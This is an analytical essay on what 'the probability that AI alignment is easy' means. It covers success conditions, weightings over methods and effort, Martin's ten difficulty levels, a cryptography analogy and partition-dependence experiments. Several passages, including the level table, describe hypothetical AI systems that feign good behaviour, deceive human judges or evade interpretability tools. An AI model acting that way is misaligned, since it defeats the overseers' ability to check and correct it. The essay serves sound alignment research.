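# How to define the probability that AI alignment is easy: weighting methods and effort

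## What the phrase "alignment is easy" leaves open

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, and to keep pursuing them once it is more capable than the people who supervise it. Developers train a large neural network on text, then adjust it with further training, and the resulting aims may differ from the ones they wanted. Anthropic, a leading AI company, uses an analogy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) to explain why greater capability makes this problem worse. A chess grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but people who supervise a system far more competent than themselves are like a novice trying to spot a grandmaster's, which is very hard.

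Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is, and many express their opinion as a probability, such as a 30% chance that alignment is easy. This number is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. The proposition need not be about the future. If someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand, the coin already shows heads or tails, but one half is still a sensible probability for heads because it describes what the guesser knows.

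Much of alignment is like the covered coin. A given kind of training either tends to produce AI systems that feign good behaviour or does not, whatever anyone believes. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, calls the full set of these technical facts the "problem profile" and describes it as uncertain but outside our control. Here, a *world* is one complete way those facts might be. We do not know which world is actual. A partition divides the possible worlds into cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out, so a person's credences in the cells add up to 1. When no evidence favours one cell over another, the principle of indifference gives them equal credence.

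So it is reasonable to have a credence in a fact that is already settled. But "alignment is easy" may not yet be specific enough to be true or false.

### Easy with what, and for how long

A tenant with the key can open a locked door in two seconds. A locksmith without the key might need twenty minutes, and an untrained visitor with a hairpin will probably still be locked out hours later. The lock is the same in all three cases, so even someone who knew the position of every pin and spring couldn't say whether it is easy to open without knowing what tool the person has and how much time. They would also need to know what counts as opening it, since a crowbar works too if a splintered frame is acceptable.

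Now suppose the visitor does not know whether the lock is cheap or high-security. A credence can express this uncertainty about the lock itself. But a 70% credence that the lock is cheap does not become a 70% credence that it is easy to open until someone specifies the tool and the time.

In alignment, the tool corresponds to a *method*, which can be a training technique, a scheme for overseeing AI systems, or a whole research programme. Time at the door corresponds to *effort*, the resources people spend on the method, in a stated unit such as researcher-years or money. "Open" corresponds to a *success condition*, the test an aligned system must pass, including how capable the system is and how reliably it has to behave.

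### How researchers speak of easy and hard worlds

In 2023, Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a well-known graph of how hard alignment might be. Its scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. (P versus NP is the open mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) Olah drew three curves over this scale, each showing how one camp spreads its credence. The graph shows well that people can be uncertain across a wide range of difficulty, but it is less clear what it measures.

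*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, uses language models to make rough estimates of the person-years behind the marks on Olah's scale. It gives 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe, about three and a half million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo, and 6,000 to 60,000 for P versus NP, based on an admittedly arbitrary guess at how near mathematicians are to finishing. P versus NP sits beyond Apollo on the scale, though it may need a hundredth of the work, and this mismatch would remain even if the figures were well off. The essay concludes that past Apollo the scale stops tracking the amount of work and starts tracking how far the problem needs a new kind of idea, which more money and staff can't simply produce.

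Commenters on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay about the easier end of the scale, interpret "as hard as the steam engine" in different ways. One takes it to mean the same total effort, however people spend it, and suggests relabelling the axis in person-hours. Another takes it to mean that current training and testing techniques, or similar ones, keep working all the way to superintelligence (systems far beyond human ability). A third takes it to mean that developers do not have to get alignment right on the first try. The first reading specifies the amount of effort but not the method, and the second does roughly the reverse. A person with the same beliefs about alignment could therefore assign quite different probabilities to the claim, depending on how they read it.

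In the same year as Olah's graph, Anthropic itself described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. Examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating, following written principles. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, and preventing it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort that can succeed. In the pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic adds that the worst of these might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

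A list of methods thus defines the optimistic scenario, an amount of effort defines the intermediate ones, and the pessimistic scenarios rule out every method at any effort. This works well enough for planning research, which was its purpose. As a partition it has a hole. If somebody next year finds a cheap new technique that solves the problem, the existing techniques were not sufficient, no great effort was necessary, and the problem was plainly solvable. That world belongs in none of the three cells. (Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* refines the same spectrum by naming the technique that suffices at each level.)

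*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) ties Olah's scale to a method. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, places us in the trivial or steam-engine world if all that remains is to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. He expects developers to manage that, though he writes, "We could still fail, even in that world". He also thinks that most current language models are pretty well aligned, and that a problem on the scale of Apollo is still very possible. These views are consistent because they concern different success conditions. People can still check today's models by reading their output, but he worries about systems whose work people can no longer check.

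The essay on the steam engine is a reply to Hubinger, and its author is much less confident. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769 had no brakes, since no earlier steam device had needed any, and by some accounts he drove it into a wall. A developer of superintelligence might not survive the equivalent mistake. A developer might also know exactly how to align a system but skip the work for fear that a competitor will get there first. Even if alignment is easy and the techniques carry over to superintelligence, the essay puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10%, an off-the-cuff figure. Whether or not that figure is right, the argument is sound, because developers might not properly use an easy method that would work.

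Published risk estimates show how much unstated assumptions about effort can matter. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The same article reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, said misalignment risk could come down to 7% given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. The two figures are similar, but they refer to slightly different disasters and, more importantly, assume very different levels of effort. Comparing them without stating those levels would be misleading.

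### The success function, the weighting and two different probabilities

The *success function* s(m, e, w) is the chance that method m, with effort e, meets the success condition in world w. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even though w fixes every technical fact about alignment, because training starts from random numbers and research teams can have good or bad luck.

The success function gives a separate answer for every combination of method and effort. To get one answer per world, someone has to say how much each combination counts. A *weighting*, μ, does this: it is a probability measure over pairs of method and effort, which means that it gives each pair (or each range of pairs, where effort varies continuously) a share of a total of 1. Averaging the success function with these shares gives the *easiness score* of a world:

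A(w) = ∫ s(m, e, w) dμ(m, e)

With a short list of pairs, the integral is a weighted sum of the pairs' chances of success, where each pair's weight is its share.

The score A(w) gives two probabilities. The *easy-world probability* is the credence that the actual world is an *easy world*, meaning one where A(w) is at least some chosen threshold τ. The *success probability* is the average of A(w) over all worlds, weighted by credence. Carlsmith computes the overall chance of avoiding failure in a similar way, by multiplying the probability of each problem profile by the chance that our civilisation copes with it, then summing the results.

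People often confuse the success probability with the easy-world probability, but two people can agree on the former and disagree on the latter. Suppose one person gives 50% credence to worlds where A(w) is 0.95 and 50% to worlds where it is 0.05, while another thinks it is 0.5 in every world. Both have a success probability of 50%. With τ at 0.6, the first person has an easy-world probability of 50% and the second person has 0%. The first person has a strong reason to find out which kind of world is actual, whereas learning this would not change the second person's estimate of success.

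The weighting can do as much damage. In an invented example, two methods each have the same fixed budget. Behavioural training rewards and penalises what a system visibly does, while interpretability-based oversight relies on attempts to read a network's internal workings. In the "open" world, bad aims show up in behaviour but the internals are too tangled to read, so behavioural training succeeds with chance 0.9 and interpretability with chance 0.2. In the "legible" world, systems hide their bad aims well but researchers can read the internals, so behavioural training succeeds with chance 0.2 and interpretability with chance 0.9. Everyone agrees on all of this and has 80% credence in the open world. The threshold τ is 0.6.

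| Share on behavioural training / interpretability | A(open) | A(legible) | Easy-world probability | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4, 1/4 | 0.725 | 0.375 | 80% | 65.5% |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0% | 55% |
| 1/4, 3/4 | 0.375 | 0.725 | 20% | 44.5% |

Three people with identical beliefs about the technical facts report 80%, 0% and 20%. The first and third disagree about which of the two worlds is easier. Carlsmith warns of this in a footnote to his use of a single spectrum of hardness, where he says that a strategy such as a heavy focus on interpretability may work on one problem profile and not on another. The answers also depend on the budget. If ten times the effort raised each 0.2 to 0.7, both worlds would pass the threshold in every row, and all three people would say 100%.

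The table contains two kinds of probability, and different evidence bears on each. The 80% credence in the open world expresses ignorance about the world, so an experiment that showed networks hiding their aims from behavioural tests ought to lower it. The shares in the left-hand column express how much each method counts, and that experiment is not evidence about what they should be. If the shares are meant as a forecast of what developers will do, then evidence about budgets, hiring and company plans bears on them. A developer's announcement that it will triple its interpretability team could then change the shares, but it would not make networks more legible. The shares obey the same arithmetic as credences, which is probably why they are easy to overlook. Two people who put the probability that alignment is easy at 80% and 20% may argue for years about experiments even though they disagree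 only about μ.

### The claim, and the choices it forces

The claim to be tested is that the easy-world probability is undefined without the weighting μ. The argument is that a credence attaches to a proposition, here that the actual world belongs to the set of easy worlds. The weighting and the threshold decide which worlds are in that set, so without the weighting there is no particular set, and the 30% is not the probability of any definite proposition. On this view the bare number is worse than imprecise, because an imprecise probability is still the probability of a definite proposition. The claim concerns only definitions built on the easiness score, and some definitions of an easy world use no weighting.

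Anyone who wants to state such a probability, or to judge somebody else's, has these choices to make, in this order:

1. The success condition: how capable a system, and how reliable.
2. The form of the definition: whether "easy" refers to the best method available, a typical method, or the one that developers will actually use.
3. The list of methods, including how finely to divide them and what to do about methods that nobody has invented yet.
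4. The scale for effort: its unit, its bounds, and whether equal steps mean equal amounts or equal multiples.
5. How method and effort depend on each other, since some methods make no sense on a small budget.
6. The source of the weights, whether a forecast, a survey, a decision about what matters, or something else.

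## Choosing the definition: the best method, a typical method or the method actually used

The success function has no value until someone says what counts as success, so the success condition comes first.

### What an aligned system has to do

Sammy Martin, in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, defines difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to guide an AI system "well enough" to reduce the risks from dangerous AI. He gives two readings of "well enough". In the first, which we can call the *indefinite-scaling condition*, a technique has to keep working however intelligent the system becomes. In the second, the *risk-reduction condition*, it only has to align systems powerful enough to lower the overall danger from AI, which might be run only inside a research laboratory. Such a system might improve cyberdefence, expose misaligned behaviour in other systems, or do alignment research.

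A technique that works at every level of capability also works at the level needed to reduce the risk. With the same weighting and threshold, at least as many worlds therefore count as easy under the risk-reduction condition as under the indefinite-scaling condition. For example, suppose someone gives 20% credence to worlds where today's techniques work at any capability, 50% to worlds where they work on systems as able as human researchers but fail on superintelligence, and 30% to worlds where they fail sooner. The probability that today's techniques suffice is then 70% if human-level research systems are enough to reduce the risk, but 20% if the techniques must scale indefinitely.

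Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, relies on this difference in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He calls the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem that might be extremely difficult. But he thinks developers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could understand its work because alignment is their own field, and if humans can figure out how to align superintelligence, so can a model with human ability. Part of his evidence comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a lot on this measure between May and November 2025, though he describes it as very imperfect. He is more optimistic about alignment than he has ever been, but mostly about meeting the easier condition of building such a model,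 so his optimism is consistent with his view of superintelligence.

In *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023), Stephen McAleese points out that an automated researcher has little value if aligning it is as hard as aligning superintelligence, since developers would still have an equally hard problem to solve. He expects aligning the researcher to be somewhat easier, because its goal is narrower, people can check its output more easily, and it has to satisfy a small team rather than all of humanity.

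But the answer also depends on how much of the research the system has to do. If AI does a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast, so automating 90% of the work makes it 10 times as fast. In 2023 Leike spoke of getting thousands of years of research done every week. McAleese calculates that even one thousand years a week would require automating about 99.998% of the work. A system that does 90% of the work under close supervision is probably much easier to align than one that does nearly all of it unsupervised, so "able to do alignment research" is still too vague to be a success condition.

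*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of tasks with no clear criteria for a good answer, on which human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways. Research agents that are not trying to sabotage anything could still make errors that nobody notices, and developers could end up with a convincing safety assessment for a misaligned system. A commenter on Leike's essay adds that human research groups make different mistakes and catch each other's, whereas copies of one model are likely to share theirs. This is a strong objection to any success condition that requires only that the automated researcher has good intentions. The condition could also require that the systems people build from the researcher's results are safe, but that would make it harder to meet and much closer to indefinite scaling.

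Eliezer Yudkowsky specifies both the capability and the reliability he would accept in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about alignment. He wants a powerful artificial general intelligence that can carry out some "pivotal" task, large enough to stop anyone else from building a system that destroys the world. He would accept any chance below 50% that it kills more than a billion people in the process, which is very low reliability by any engineering standard. He adds that developers who got this far could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort, so in his view the exact reliability hardly matters and almost all of the difficulty comes from the capability.

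He also argues that no weak system could perform such a task, which would mean that any system able to remove the danger is itself dangerous. If he is right, the risk-reduction condition is hardly easier than indefinite scaling, and Leike's easier target doesn't exist. Martin disagrees because he thinks many smaller contributions could add up. Two people could therefore agree on how well every technique works at every capability level but disagree about which worlds are easy, because they disagree about how capable a system the world needs.

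### Whether capability needs its own axis

McAleese drew a chart with the capability that alignment research requires on one axis and the difficulty of aligning the system on the other. Martin, whose ten levels lie on a single line, replied in a comment that McAleese's way was "better on reflection". But *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), the follow-up to the ten levels, goes back to one axis on the grounds that people's views on the two questions are correlated. People who think alignment takes very elaborate feedback tend to think that only drastic feats, such as building self-replicating nanotechnology, would make the world safe, while those who think simpler feedback is enough tend to believe that automated cybersecurity and similar tasks would be sufficient.

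The correlation may well be real, but it is mainly between opinions. It justifies using a single scale to sort the camps in a debate, but not to define a proposition, because the capability the world needs can change while the facts about training stay the same. A commenter on *How difficult is AI Alignment?* makes roughly this point, saying that the required capability probably depends more on whether attack or defence has the advantage in fields such as biotechnology. The reply concedes that this balance may be the most important factor overall. If someone invented a weapon that was very hard to defend against, the world might need a more capable protective system, even though no training technique had become better or worse.

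McAleese later suggested describing a world by the slope of alignment difficulty against capability. In easy worlds, alignment gets only slightly harder as capability grows. This is helpful, but today's models alone are a poor basis for estimating the slope. MIRI's essay argues that many alignment problems will first appear in systems that are already dangerous. If so, difficulty would barely rise at first and then rise sharply. It is safer to include one capability level in the success condition and give a separate probability for each level of interest.

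### Three definitions

The table gives the three definitions of "easy". M is a list of admissible methods, B is a budget, and τ is the threshold that the chance of success must reach.

| Definition | World w counts as easy if | Inputs besides s and τ | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | the maximum of s(m, e, w), over m in M and e ≤ B, is at least τ | the list M and the budget B | Could anyone solve the problem with these resources? |
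| Typical method | A(w) ≥ τ | the weighting μ | How much does success depend on choosing the right method? |
| Actual method | s(m\*, e\*, w) ≥ τ, where developers will use method m\* with effort e\* | a forecast of m\* and e\* | Will the developers' attempt work? |

To get from any of these definitions to a probability, a person also needs credences over the worlds.

The best-method definition is useful to a government or funder deciding whether a research effort of a given size could work at all. Martin's scale is close to this definition. It sorts worlds by the least advanced technique that suffices, and since he builds each technique on the ones before it, every world has exactly one level. Someone who takes "easy" to mean levels 1 to 3, where ordinary training on human or AI feedback is enough, can add up their credences in those three levels without choosing a weighting. But the scale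 only lists techniques and does not specify how much effort goes into them. Martin says he does not know how technically difficult each technique will be, and he thinks interpretability could be easier than scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI), although it is higher on the scale.

The typical-method definition measures how easily developers can succeed without choosing the best method. Suppose nine out of ten methods work in one world and only one in ten works in another. Both worlds count as easy under the best-method definition, but developers who pick badly, or who can't tell the methods apart, are far more likely to succeed in the first. The easiness score needs the weighting to capture this difference.

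People who want to forecast what will happen need the definition based on the method actually used. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* suggests that optimists often ask whether we *could* solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether we *will*, and that the second question allows for many more ways to fail. Ryan Greenblatt makes the related point in the Transformer article that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

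We may learn little about the problem itself from a forecast of this kind. McAleese cites a 2023 Manifold forecasting market that gave OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on aligning superintelligence, a 14% chance of solving the problem in four years. The forecast is well defined because it specifies both the team and the deadline, but the probability could be low because alignment is hard, because the team was too small, or because four years is too short.

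"Easy" is a poor word for the actual-method definition, because a chief executive who halves the safety budget can turn an easy world into a hard one without changing any technical fact about alignment. "The probability that developers will succeed at alignment" is clearer. That is still not the probability that all goes well, because it leaves out whether people then use aligned systems to reduce the risk, which *How difficult is AI Alignment?* treats as a separate "deployment problem".

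A best-method probability is an upper limit on the other two if all three definitions use the same success condition and threshold and consider only admissible methods within the budget. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so every world that is easy for a typical method is also easy for the best one. The same holds for the actual method, since it is one of the methods from which the best is chosen. In the earlier example with behavioural training and interpretability, each world contains a method that succeeds with chance 0.9, so both worlds count as easy under the best-method definition whatever the shares. Anyone who takes a best-method probability as a forecast will be too optimistic, possibly by a wide margin.

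The threshold should depend on the decision. Someone deciding whether to keep building more capable systems could reasonably set τ at 95%, because failure might be irreversible, whereas a funder choosing between research projects might accept a much lower figure. τ is different from the reliability in the success condition. Under Yudkowsky's condition, an acceptable system may have an almost 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If a method has a 95% chance of producing an acceptable system, the chance of avoiding more than a billion deaths could still be slightly under one half.

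### The objection that no weighting is needed

Only the typical-method definition contains a weighting, so a critic can reject the claim under test outright. A credence needs a precise proposition, but the proposition doesn't have to say how much each method counts. For example, "At least one of these five methods, with at most 10,000 researcher-years, has a 95% chance of aligning a human-level research system" is precise once the critic has named the five methods and described the system.

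*How difficult is AI Alignment?* also supports the critic. It claims that once a system's architecture, intended tasks, training data and feedback are fixed, whether the system will behave as desired is "a matter of logical necessity". This is slightly too strong if training involves chance, but the probability of good behaviour is still fixed in that case. We can be uncertain about such a fact in the same way as about the covered coin.

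The objection is correct and refutes the general form of the claim. But the best-method definition has its own weakness, which concerns what may go on the list M.

Suppose the best-method definition allows any method. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers that can be copied for very little money, and one allowed method is to write down the numbers of the finished system. In every world where an aligned system of the required capability is possible, some list of numbers is that system, and writing down those numbers succeeds at roughly the cost of storing them. The maximum in the best-method definition is therefore 1 in all of these worlds, so "alignment is easy" means only that alignment is possible.

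Hardly anyone uses the word "easy" this way, as Yudkowsky's views show. In MIRI's essay, he argues that we are not on course to survive superintelligence. But he also says that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to the ReLU, a function inside neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. It is extremely simple and works much better than the complicated function that most networks used before it, but the field took decades to discover and adopt it. With an unrestricted list of methods and a limit of six months' work, Yudkowsky would have to agree that alignment is probably easy.

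### Rogaway and the program that nobody can write

Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions. A hash function turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. Many security systems depend on nobody being able to find a *collision*, a pair of different texts with the same fingerprint. A natural definition is that a hash function is secure if no efficient program outputs a collision for it.

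In *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2007), the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway explains why this definition fails. There are 2ⁿ possible fingerprints but more than 2ⁿ strings of at most n bits, so at least two of those strings share a fingerprint. A program that prints these two strings is short and fast. Such a program exists for every hash function, so no hash function is secure under this definition, even if nobody knows which two strings the program should print.

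*A footnote on collision-resistance*, a post on a cryptography blog, makes the same point about the widely used hash function SHA-512. People who call it collision-resistant mean that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody knows a program that finds a collision. The post jokes that a formal version of this statement might have to include details as incidental as whether a certain laboratory has run out of coffee pods.

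The program with the two strings corresponds to the file with the finished system. The program certainly exists, and so does the file wherever alignment is possible. Both take little effort to use, and the whole difficulty is in finding them. Rogaway discusses two ways to avoid this problem, and each has a counterpart in alignment.

The traditional remedy is to replace the single hash function with a large family of them, each labelled by a public key. An attacker receives a random key, and cryptographers measure the chance that the attacker finds a collision for that key. A program with one stored pair no longer helps much, since in a good family that pair collides for very few keys. This works, but it introduces a probability distribution. Rogaway objects that nobody seems to have drawn SHA-1, an older standard function, at random from any family. The counterpart in alignment is to make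 people choose a method before they know which world is actual, then average its success over the worlds. A person who picks a file of numbers under those conditions will almost certainly pick a useless one.

Rogaway's own remedy is to ask that a security proof contain an explicit recipe for turning any attack on a larger system, such as a digital signature scheme, into a collision in the hash function. Anyone who knows how to forge a signature then also knows how to find a collision, or how to break some other part of the scheme. This remedy needs no distribution over hash functions. It depends on what people can actually write down, so its counterpart in alignment is to count only methods that someone can already describe in full.

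### What it costs to find a method

Most people who call alignment hard mean that it is hard to find a method that works. A definition that matches this meaning has to include the effort of searching, which depends on what people try and in what order.

In a hypothetical world, exactly one of 1,000 candidate methods works, and testing each takes 10 researcher-years. If all 1,000 are admissible, alignment in this world is easy under the best-method definition with a budget of 10 researcher-years. But researchers who can't tell the candidates apart and try them in random order would test only 100 in 1,000 researcher-years, giving them a 10% chance of success. They would need 9,500 researcher-years for a 95% chance. If their intuitions are good enough to put the right candidate among the first 20, 200 researcher-years are enough. To say how hard alignment is in this world, we therefore need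 a model of the search, in the form of a probability distribution over what the researchers try.

The calculation assumes that a failed test does no harm. But Yudkowsky argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence would leave nobody to try again. He thinks people would work out which ideas are right if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

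If there is only one attempt, the chance of success in a given world is the average of the methods' chances of success, weighted by the probability that developers choose each method. If the amount of effort also varies, the average covers effort levels too. This average is the easiness score, with the developers' choice probabilities as the weighting. The typical-method definition therefore fits a single irreversible attempt. If people could try every method, the best-method definition would fit instead.

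A critic who considers the best *search strategy* instead of the best method still needs weights. Without a further restriction, the best strategy in any world is to start with the candidate that works there, so the strategy again contains the answer. The critic therefore has to limit the strategies to those that people could follow given what they know now. People's credences about the worlds then determine what they should try first. This is an improvement, because the weights follow from the credences and nobody has to choose them separately. Even a fixed order of testing involves weights, since it is a distribution with all of its probability on one sequence.

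None of this affects a short, fixed list of known methods. For example, a competent team might have five techniques it could apply tomorrow from published instructions, a budget large enough to try all five, and tests that reveal failure before it does harm. Finding the techniques takes no effort because people have already found them. The credence that at least one of them works is well defined without weighting, so the claim under test is false in cases like this.

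In practice, few lists are this simple. If the budget covers only one of the five techniques, the best-method definition assumes that developers will pick the right one. If failures stay hidden until a system is in use, a budget for all five doesn't help much.

Another, less obvious problem is that people may know a method only by name. Developers can follow the RLHF procedure today, but level 6 of Martin's scale relies on advanced interpretability tools, level 8 on theoretical insights that he hopes will inspire new techniques, and level 9 on a new paradigm to replace deep learning. To estimate the success function for these entries, someone has to judge how likely researchers are to discover a working version with a given amount of effort, which again depends on what they will try. The best-method definition then has a weighting inside its success function, where it is much harder to notice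 and criticise than an explicit weighting would be.

Considering only a short list of known methods also makes the question narrower than the one most people have in mind. A 30% credence that one of five existing techniques works doesn't tell us how likely researchers are to invent a sixth that works. To count a world with such a sixth technique as easy, we would have to include methods that nobody has described yet, and then the effort needed to find them matters again.

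## Listing the methods, and why equal weights on a list do not settle the number

Any definition that covers more than one method needs a list of methods. The ten-level scale in Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* is probably the most complete published list. Martin defines each level by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society).

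| Level | Technique that is enough | What a world at this level is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special ("alignment by default") | Systems do the common-sense version of what their rewards or instructions imply, unless someone trains them towards plainly bad aims |
| 2 | RLHF | Careful human feedback works if it covers a wide range of situations, including edge cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human feedback alone is too thin, but AI-generated feedback fills the gaps |
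| 4 | Scalable oversight | Systems learn to deceive human judges, but better-than-human oversight of their behaviour removes the habit |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | AI systems must first help people invent better oversight |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Even perfect feedback on behaviour leaves deception in place, so overseers have to look inside the network |
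| 7 | Experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Systems also evade the interpretability tools, but people can still contain and study them |
| 8 | Theoretical research | Abilities jump so suddenly that experiments are useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | Nobody can align a deep learning system, whatever they change about it |
| 10 | None | Alignment is impossible in principle |

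The scale is ordinal, so it ranks the levels without measuring the distance between them. This means a level 4 world is not twice as hard as a level 2 world, and calculating someone's "average level" makes no sense. Martin's rough impression is that the jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are big.

Martin expects each technique to solve every problem the earlier ones solve and more, though he is open to correction and notes that researchers disagree about which techniques fix which failures. The order seems least convincing at level 9, because a paradigm that replaces deep learning can't build on tools made for neural networks. There could easily be worlds where RLHF works and the new paradigm doesn't, and the scale has no proper place for them.

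One commenter on *Ten Levels* recommends assigning a probability to each level instead of giving a single probability of doom. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* illustrates this with four example curves. One peaks at the low levels but leaves some chance that alignment is extremely hard, which the article describes as typical of what many AI companies say. Another is more spread out, a third represents the view of pessimists who want to pause AI development, and the last has two peaks.

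These curves show credences in worlds, not weights on methods. The two are easy to confuse because they share the same ten labels. Someone whose credence is mostly on level 6 believes that alignment requires at least interpretability-based oversight. But a person can give the level 6 technique a large weight, perhaps because a big developer has built its plans around it, while being fairly sure that RLHF would be enough.

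### Equal weights on the techniques

Suppose someone has no idea which techniques matter most and gives all nine the same weight (level 10 has no technique). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the budget is fixed and that each technique either certainly works or certainly fails. In a world of level k, the techniques from level k up to level 9 work. There are 10 − k of them, so the easiness score is

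A(w) = (10 − k)/9

A level 1 world scores 1 and a level 10 world scores 0. With the threshold τ at 0.6, a level 4 world counts as easy because it scores 6/9, or about 0.67, while a level 5 world falls just below the threshold at 5/9, or about 0.56. A person with 10% credence in each level therefore assigns a 40% probability to an easy world.

Suppose someone objects that interpretability-based oversight is really four techniques: looking for single features inside a network, tracing larger circuits, training a second model to detect deception, and penalising a system that spends suspiciously long on simple questions. Counting them separately lengthens the list from nine entries to twelve. In a level 5 world, eight of the twelve work, so that world scores 0.67 and now counts as easy. The probability of an easy world rises to 50%.

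Somebody else splits RLHF into four variants and leaves the interpretability entries unchanged. This list also has twelve entries, but the three new ones work only in worlds of levels 1 and 2. A level 4 world now scores 6/12 and a level 3 world scores 7/12. Both fall below the threshold, so the probability of an easy world drops to 20%. In both cases, the technical facts and everyone's credences in the ten levels stay the same.

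Equal weights on the original nine entries also give an odd result. In 2023, Martin placed the techniques that developers were applying to their best models between levels 2 and 3, with substantial research on levels 4 to 6. A level 4 world still counts as easy, even though everything in use at the time would have failed there. It passes the threshold partly because the list includes techniques such as a replacement for deep learning, which gets as much weight as RLHF although Martin thinks the hopes for finding one are "pretty thin". Weighting the entries equally therefore amounts to a strange forecast of what developers will do.

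### Equal credences in the worlds

A person might avoid weights on techniques by defining "easy" as levels 1 to 3, as in the best-method definition. They still need credences in the levels. If they have no evidence, they could use the principle of indifference, but the credences they get will depend on how they divide the possibilities.

| How the possibilities are divided | Cells | Easy cells | Probability from equal shares |
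|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's ten levels | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Levels 4 and 5 merged | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Level 2 split in two | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Levels 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| "Easy" or "not easy" | 2 | 1 | 50% |

All of these divisions are reasonable. Levels 4 and 5 could be merged because both are forms of scalable oversight. Level 2 could be split into worlds where RLHF works because networks have a natural bias towards honesty, which Martin mentions as one possible reason, and worlds where it works for some other reason. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* discusses the scale in the three bands of the fourth row. "Easy" refers to the same set of worlds in every row, so the differences come entirely from how the worlds are divided.

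The effect seems even larger if we divide the disagreement differently. People who expect alignment "by default" can mean that advanced intelligence brings good aims with it, that commercial incentives are enough to stop companies from deploying dangerous systems, or that incentives are enough when combined with an ordinary amount of concern, social pressure and regulation. Others may think that alignment takes a special but feasible effort, or that it is out of reach unless the world severely restricts AI development. Three of these five positions are forms of alignment by default, so equal weights give it a probability of 60%, twice the figure from Martin's scale.

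But this comparison is only rough, because the events are different. The five positions concern incentives and institutions as well as techniques. If alignment required scalable oversight and companies developed it for commercial reasons, that would count as alignment by default in one of the five senses, but as level 4 on Martin's scale. The name "strong alignment by default" is also unreliable, because at Martin's level 1 developers can still create a dangerous system by training it towards bad aims, whereas under the strongest of the five positions a misaligned superintelligence may be impossible. Some of the gap between 30% and 60% therefore comes from people asking different questions.

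### How a list influences the people who read it

This may matter in practice even though researchers who know the field would hardly give every level the same credence. Psychologists have found that people with relevant information still drift towards giving equal shares to whatever possibilities a question brings to mind, an effect they call *partition dependence*.

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, and so a probability of one half. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and so a probability of one seventh. Over three questions of this kind, 49% of the 53 people given the second type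 of wording answered with the probability that comes from dividing the longer list equally (one seventh in this example), compared with 19% of the 41 given the first type.

To test whether the second wording just makes any event sound less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked about a group of events whose equal share was above one half. This time the wording that pointed to the longer list raised the average answer, from 61% to 72%. In another experiment, people judged a job applicant's chances after reading part of a recommendation letter. The median answer was 40% with the wording that suggested a yes-or-no question and 23% with the one that suggested a longer list. This experiment is the closest to judgements about alignment, because people had some evidence but not enough to settle the matter.

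The original experiments had only 20 to 74 people in each condition. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans and fixed their main criteria for success in advance. Average estimates for Sunday were 32% and 27%, a much smaller difference than that between one half and one seventh. For the job applicant they were 60% and 48%. There was no longer a clear effect in a question about the best-performing share in a stock index, or in an experiment where people chose between payments instead of stating probabilities. Ding and Feldman consider the replication mostly successful, but most of the effects were weaker than in the original.

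*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, by Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), extends the finding to a procedure that professional analysts often use, in which an expert gives a probability for each event on a prepared list. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities for all the listed events and adjust too little for what they know. If so, a researcher who fills in Martin's ten levels starts near 30% for levels 1 to 3 combined, while one who is asked only whether alignment is easy starts near 50%.

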